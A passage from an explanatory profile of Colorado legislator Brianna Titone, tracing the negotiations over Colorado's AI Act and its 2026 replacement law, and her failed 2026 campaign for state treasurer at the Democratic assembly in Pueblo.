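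In a draft of its recommendations, the Colorado AI Impact Task Force (2025) said compromise was achievable on many issues but noted "distinct differences" between industry and public interest groups. They differed over the small-business exemption, which some task force members wanted to extend to developers. According to the newsletter Byte Back, Titone argued at the final hearing that a company's impact mattered, not its size. Her argument is stronger for developers than for deployers, because a firm with ten employees can sell hiring software to hundreds of employers.

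### The 2025 negotiations

In the 2025 regular session, Rodriguez and Titone sponsored Senate Bill 25-318 to amend the Act, but the bill failed. Titone said the sponsors knew the industry was dissatisfied and had tried to address this, but that companies were "more interested in trying to get the law to go away altogether", according to Denver7's *Colorado's artificial intelligence law faces uncertain future*.

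Some evidence supports that complaint. The Colorado Technology Association said it wanted the Act's start postponed to at least 2027 so that it could resolve its concerns, but it also backed a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Kelly Kinnebrew, a Boulder psychologist who had developed an AI platform and testified against the original Act, was less opposed. She liked the clearer exemptions for start-ups in the 2025 bill.

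Polis called a special session that August, mainly to close a $750 million state budget gap, and asked legislators to take up the AI law too. Before it began, Rodriguez and Titone offered a large concession that would drop the requirement for developers to proactively assess their systems to protect people from discrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *Businesses Face Softer AI Rules in Potential Colorado Compromise* (2025).

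Their new bill, Senate Bill 25B-004, still put heavy responsibility on developers, but in a different way. An early version made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. Under that rule, an injured person can generally collect the full damages from either company, so a developer could have had to pay for harm that was partly its customer's fault.

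By Sunday, August 24, negotiators had a tentative deal. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the deal fell apart on Monday morning, mainly over how liable the companies should be when their technology leads to discrimination. Rodriguez then cut the bill down to a single change, moving the Act's start from February to June 30, 2026.

Titone, who had been ready to accept the compromise, took her name off the bill that night. "I'm not going to support kicking the can down the road," she told The Colorado Sun. She urged colleagues to vote no and said the big technology companies did not want "any liability". The House still passed the delay 48 to 14, and the Senate passed it 29 to 3. Democrats cast all but two of the votes against it.

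Furman welcomed the extra time and said a rushed session would have produced "bad policy". Some Democrats also supported a delay. Michael Carter, who had sponsored a competing bill with industry support, asked for "breathing room", and William Lindstedt, who had sponsored a moderate bill, called a delay "extremely prudent", according to the Kiowa County Press.

Consumer and labor groups were closer to Titone's position. In a joint brief before the session, four of them, including Consumer Reports and the AFL-CIO, accused big technology and venture capital firms of having "moved the goalposts", according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. But the groups also warned against substantial changes to the Act, so they were not endorsing every concession Titone had been willing to make.

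Besides liability, another major obstacle was agreeing on what counted as an "automated decision-making system", according to Titone (Governing, *Inside the Controversy Over Colorado’s AI Law*, 2025). Without a delay, the Act would have taken effect a few weeks into the 2026 session. That might have pushed the industry to settle, but companies would have had to start complying with rules that the sponsors wanted to change.

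### The 2026 replacement

Polis then formed a working group of people from technology, business, labor and law. Its framework became Senate Bill 26-189, which was introduced on May 1, 2026, and which Polis signed on May 14. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists four prime sponsors: Rodriguez and James Coleman in the Senate, and Monica Duran and Jennifer Bacon in the House. Titone is not among them, though Bacon had sponsored the August bill with her.

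Titone co-sponsored the bill. On May 8 she seconded the motion that sent it from the Appropriations Committee to the full House, according to the Colorado General Assembly. The next day she voted for it, and it passed 57 to 6, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Senate vote was 34 to 1.

Her support for this bill was consistent with her objection in August to a delay that settled nothing. The bill delayed the law again, to January 1, 2027, but it also settled how to divide liability between developers and deployers, the issue that had ended the August talks.

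The new law applies to automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, whereas the 2024 Act required only that it could change the outcome. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments. It keeps notice, correction and human review, and developers must still give deployers documentation. It also removes legal services from the covered areas and ends the exemption for employers with fewer than 50 workers, though most of the duties covered by that exemption are gone too.

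Most of the new law, apparently including its repeal of the 2024 Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Read literally, that would leave the 2024 Act in force from June 30 until then. But KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* described the bill as moving the start of AI regulation from June to January.

### An example: a rejected job applicant

Suppose a warehouse company with 400 employees receives 600 applications for a supervisor's job. Software from another company scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and a recruiter reads only the top 50 applications. The company rejects a 58-year-old woman who scored 61. The software misread her résumé and recorded her forklift certificate as expired. It may also give older applicants lower scores.

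Both laws would cover the software, because its scores determine whose applications the recruiter reads.

| | 2024 Act | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Checks for bias | The company assesses the risk every year | No such duty |
| Notice | The company tells her directly, if it can, before the decision | A prominent notice or link near the application form is enough |
| Explanation | Main reasons, the score's contribution, and the types and sources of data | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the software's role; types and sources of data on request |
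| The certificate error | She can correct it | She can correct it, but has no right to correct the score itself |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, as far as commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

The applicant could probably get the certificate error fixed under either law. The replacement even defines human review better. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the software, must look at the relevant evidence, and may not simply default to the score.

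The applicant can't detect the possible age bias from her own rejection, because the pattern would appear only to someone who compared the scores of all 600 people. The 2024 Act required the company to look for that risk and to notify the attorney general if it discovered discrimination, but the new law requires neither.

She could still sue under existing discrimination law. The new law divides damages according to fault, so if a court awarded her $100,000 and found the software company 70 percent at fault, that company would normally owe $70,000. The law also voids contract terms that would make one company cover damages for the other's discrimination. The software company is not liable, though, if the employer used its software in a way the software company had not intended, marketed or agreed to.

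### Workable at last, or stripped of its protections?

Rodriguez called the replacement a bill that "nobody’s thrilled with, but everyone can live with" (Wilson, 2026, *These tech regulation laws passed the Colorado Legislature this year*). He told CBS News (2026) that his original law had been "pretty aggressive". Morris Saunders said the replacement was more workable for start-ups and small businesses. Forseth, who had testified against the 2024 bill, spoke for a coalition of labor and consumer groups. She called the replacement a "good first step" and welcomed its path for holding developers accountable.

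Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, voted for the bill because he thought some regulation was better than none, but he told KUNC that it did "nowhere near enough". He wanted people to be able to sue for themselves. Samayoa (2026) argued in *Colorado just blinked on AI and we're going to pay for it* that describing the software's role in a decision does not explain its reasoning.

Samayoa has found a gap between the law and what its supporters promised. In Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), Bacon said rejected applicants deserve to know "what criteria went into that decision". The 2024 Act required disclosure of the main reasons for a decision, but its replacement requires only a plain description of the decision and the technology's part in it. The attorney general must adopt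 rules on these disclosures by January 1, 2027, and could ask for more detail.

Enforcement may matter as much as the law's wording. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time position. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to fix a violation, though those that break the law knowingly or repeatedly may not get that time.

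As critics say, the state gave up its main tool for finding discrimination before anyone complains. But that tool depended on companies examining themselves honestly, and Colorado never found out how well it would work.

### Federal limits on state laws

Titone has also defended the states' power to regulate AI. When Congress considered the ten-year ban in 2025, she called its length "astronomical" given how quickly the technology was developing. She wrote in an email published by the Kiowa County Press that a "free-for-all" would expose people to situations "we haven’t yet conceived of".

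In June 2026 she, Rodriguez and four other Colorado legislators signed a letter opposing a three-year ban in a draft congressional bill, which was aimed at state laws on developing AI models. The letter had 203 signatories from 42 states, according to Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Colorado's new law deals mostly with how companies use AI, so it is unclear how much of it the ban would have blocked.

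The 2024 Act remained a target even after the legislature voted to replace it. In July, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a Trump administration proposal against state AI laws singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

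## Why did she run for state treasurer, and why did she miss the ballot?

Term limits kept Titone from running for the House again in 2026, so she ran for state treasurer. Dave Young, the Democrat who had held that job since 2019, had also reached his term limit. She announced her campaign on February 26, 2025. It ended on March 28, 2026, when she fell about a dozen votes short of qualifying for the primary ballot at a party meeting in Pueblo.

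### What the treasurer does

The treasurer holds the state's money and invests it until the state needs it. The treasurer also sits on the board of the Public Employees' Retirement Association (PERA), the pension fund for public workers, and manages the state's unclaimed property, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Unclaimed property is mostly money that its owners have lost track of, such as forgotten bank accounts and uncashed checks. Colorado held more than $2 billion of it when Titone entered the race, according to KUNC's *Colorado Rep. Brianna Titone announces campaign for state treasurer*.

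### Her case for the job

Titone said she would protect PERA, invest carefully and make government more efficient. She pointed to her posts on the Finance, Appropriations and Joint Technology committees, and said she had spent her career on "complex financial and policy challenges", according to CPR News' *State Rep. Brianna Titone of Arvada to run for State Treasurer*. The committee work is relevant, but it differs from managing a portfolio.

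She gave Westword a longer list of goals. She wanted to improve the unclaimed property system, revisit a "baby bond" program (in which a state sets money aside for children until they are adults), and find ways around the limits on how much revenue the state can keep under the Taxpayer's Bill of Rights (TABOR), an amendment to the state constitution. *Inside Brianna Titone's Mission to Make Colorado Fairer for Everyone* (Sullivan, 2025) also describes a plan to cut waste by reallocating resources the government wasn't using.

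As treasurer, Titone could have acted alone to make unclaimed property easier to recover, but she would have needed the legislature for baby bonds and would have had only one seat on PERA's board.

She also wanted to use the office to speak out. Young had criticized President Trump's tariffs and his freeze on federal funding, and Titone said she would do the same and might also comment on social policy. After Trump's re-election, she had hesitated to run because she expected attacks on her as a transgender candidate, but she decided that people needed "to see someone standing up".

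### The tax-credit bill

In 2026 Titone sponsored a bill that dealt with the treasurer's work. To raise cash for the budget in 2025, the legislature had let the treasury sell insurers credits against their future state taxes on premiums. One law allowed up to $125 million in credits, sold for at least 80 cents on the dollar, and another allowed the same amount to help fund health insurance subsidies. The sales had raised about $150 million but disappointed legislators, according to The Sum & Substance's *Sale of tax credits to balance budget hasn't been as popular*.

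House Bill 26-1346 lets companies other than insurers buy unsold tax credits and resell them to insurers. Suppose an investment firm pays the treasury $800,000 for a $1 million credit and sells it to an insurer for $900,000. The firm and the insurer each gain $100,000. The sale works much like a loan to the state, which gets $800,000 now and gives up $1 million in tax later. The bill gives the state more lenders but doesn't lower its borrowing cost.

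Titone and Steven Woodrow presented the bill to the House Finance Committee on April 16, and a treasury representative testified in favor, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1346* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it on June 1, according to Insurance Business' *Colorado law lets non-insurers buy unsold insurance premium tax credits* (2026). Titone had introduced the bill four days after losing at the assembly, too late for it to help her campaign. BillSponsor's *Colorado House Bill 1346* (2026) lists Jeff Bridges, who had just beaten her, as a co-sponsor.

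### What would have been historic

The Colorado Sun first reported that a win would make Titone the second transgender person elected statewide in the United States, after Sarah McBride, who won Delaware's only U.S. House seat in 2024. On March 3, 2025, the Sun corrected this to "at least the third" because Kim Coco Iwamoto had won an at-large seat on Hawaii's Board of Education in 2006. KUNC used the earlier count.

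Titone herself claimed that she would be the first openly transgender person elected to a statewide *executive* office. McBride's election doesn't contradict this, because McBride is a legislator. Iwamoto's might, because an education board helps run schools and does not pass laws. The claim holds if it means an office held by one person, like governor or treasurer, which is probably what Titone meant. Sullivan wrote that Titone was already one of three transgender officials in "executive-level positions", but Titone was a state representative.

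### Her rivals

Jerry DiTullio, the Jefferson County treasurer, entered the race first, in 2023. In Westword's *Jerry DiTullio is Running for Colorado State Treasurer*, he said his investments had earned the county more than $30 million in 2024, above its previous record of $18 million, though high interest rates would have helped any treasurer that year. He argued that legislators were wrong for the job because they want to spend money and make laws, and the treasurer "is not a policy-making position". Young, however, had spent eight years in the House before becoming treasurer, and DiTullio's own main proposal, a state-owned bank like North Dakota's, would have needed the legislature's approval.

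John Mikos, a retired Army lieutenant colonel and consultant, had chaired the Democratic Party in El Paso County. He also wanted a state bank to provide capital to parts of Colorado that struggle to attract investment.

Jeff Bridges, a state senator from Greenwood Village and a sponsor of the 2024 electronics repair law, entered the race after Titone. He had chaired the Joint Budget Committee, which writes the state budget, and was its vice chair by the time of the assembly. In his statement on Jeffco Democrats' *Statewide Candidates* page, he promised to protect PERA and "fix TABOR", much as Titone did. His distinctive idea was to move state money out of national securities and into Colorado companies, housing and local infrastructure. This related more directly to the treasurer's central duty than most of Titone's proposals did. However, local investments can be harder to sell when the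 state needs cash.

Titone began with endorsements from a dozen Democratic legislators, including Senators Dafna Michaelson Jenet and Lisa Cutter and Representative Javier Mabrey. But House Majority Leader Monica Duran and two other legislators backed DiTullio. He later left the race. In a post on his campaign site, he endorsed Bridges and asked the delegates who supported him to vote for Bridges at the assembly.

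Their campaign funds are harder to compare. Titone's campaign site, Brianna for Treasurer, said she faced "well-funded opponents" and listed the maximum donation as $1,450. Colorado Pols (2026), a political blog, reported after the first quarter of 2026 that Bridges had more than seven times as much cash as Kevin Grantham, the Republican candidate. That does not show whether Bridges had more than Titone, or how much more.

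Titone had looked like a strong candidate before Bridges entered the race. Colorado Pols called her the first serious contender for the nomination and at one point put her chance of winning the office at 60 percent.

### Two routes to the ballot

A Colorado candidate can get on a major party's primary ballot by collecting voters' signatures or winning votes at the party's assembly, and can try both. Candidates for governor and U.S. senator need 12,000 signatures, 1,500 from each of the eight congressional districts, according to The Denver Gazette's *Phil Weiser wins top spot in Colorado’s Democratic gubernatorial primary*.

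The assembly route begins with precinct caucuses, where party members choose delegates to county assemblies. In 2026 the caucuses were on March 3 and the state assembly was on March 28. A candidate who relies on the assembly alone needs at least 30 percent of the delegates' votes, so at most three candidates can qualify this way for an office. A candidate who also submits enough valid signatures needs only 10 percent.

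Signatures can therefore keep a candidate in the race after a poor result at the assembly. Michael Dougherty, who was running for attorney general, won only 17 percent of the delegates but competed in the June primary because he had submitted a petition. Titone won 29 percent but had no petition. No other Democrat running for treasurer had one either, and the deadline had passed on March 18.

### The vote in Pueblo

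Bridges won 44 percent, Titone 29 percent and Mikos 27 percent of roughly 1,350 delegates, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). A candidate needed 30 percent, or about 405 votes, to qualify for the ballot.

| Candidate | Share | Approximate votes | Compared with 405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Bridges | 44% | 594 | 189 over |
| Brianna Titone | 29.1% | 393 | 12 short |
| John Mikos | 27% | 365 | 40 short |

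*Weiser, Gonzales take top spots on Colorado's 2026 Democratic primary ballot* (Woodruff, 2026) put Titone's share at 29.1 percent. This is more precise than the rounded 29 percent, which could mean she fell anywhere from 7 to 20 votes short. Woodruff reported more than 1,400 votes in the U.S. Senate contest, and The Denver Gazette put attendance at nearly 1,500. Even with 1,500 votes, a share of 29.1 percent would have left her only 13 or 14 short. The Gazette reported "just over a dozen". The exact number remains uncertain because the voter totals are approximate and news accounts gave percentages instead of vote counts.

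The Colorado Sun called her elimination the "biggest shocker" of the day. Bridges would be alone on the June ballot.

### Why she lost

Under the rules, Titone would have made the ballot with votes to spare if she had submitted a valid petition. News accounts do not explain why she didn't. Gathering signatures across the state takes a lot of money or volunteers, and no one in the race did it, so she may have thought she could safely reach 30 percent.

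It is less clear why she fell just short, with 29 percent, or whether her speech helped or hurt her. In it she attacked Bridges, telling delegates to pick him if they wanted "another Bennet or Hickenlooper", a reference to Colorado's two Democratic U.S. senators. There was some reason to think this would work, since the same delegates gave 74 percent to Julie Gonzales, who was challenging Senator John Hickenlooper, and 90 percent to Phil Weiser, who was running for governor against Senator Michael Bennet. But neither senator took part in the assembly, while Bridges was there to make his own case. Titone had also spent more than seven years in the legislature, so a delegate who was tired of incumbents could have chosen Mikos.

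Gayle Dixon, a delegate from Pagosa Springs, told The Colorado Sun that Bridges had impressed her "with his qualifications". Her comment fits with his budget experience, but she was only one of more than a thousand delegates.

DiTullio's endorsement may also have kept Titone off the ballot. Both came from Jefferson County, and about a dozen of his former delegates could have put her on the ballot by choosing her over Bridges. Nobody has reported how many delegates he had or how they voted. A similar number of Mikos's supporters could also have put her on the ballot. Accounts of the assembly contain no evidence that delegates rejected her because she is transgender.

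The assembly vote does not show that Titone would have lost a primary. Colorado Pols' *Assemblies Are Fun, But Elections Are What Matter* (2026) argued that delegates are a poor guide to primary voters, who are far more numerous and include people who belong to neither party. The 2026 results only partly support that argument. Weiser, Jena Griswold and Amanda Gonzalez all led their assembly votes and then won contested primaries for governor, attorney general and secretary of state. Gonzales was the only assembly leader in a contested statewide race who lost. Bridges led Titone by 15 points among delegates and would probably have started a primary as the favorite.

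### The November results and what comes next

Grantham, a former president of the state Senate, was also unopposed in his primary, according to The Sum & Substance's *Weiser wins and Kirkmeyer leads in gubernatorial primaries*. Bridges beat him in November with 58.85 percent of the vote, according to Focal News' *Colorado Certifies 2026 Election* (2026). Democrats won every statewide office that year, so the decision in Pueblo had in practice nearly decided who would become treasurer.

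Danielle Varda won Titone's House seat and will take over in January 2027. In March, the Colorado Democratic Party (2026) listed Varda as the only Democrat to qualify for the District 27 primary through the assembly.

As of early December 2026, Titone had not publicly announced what she would do after leaving the House. Her treasurer campaign had also raised money for a leadership fund to help other candidates. She named it the 439 Fund, presumably after the number of votes by which she won her first election.
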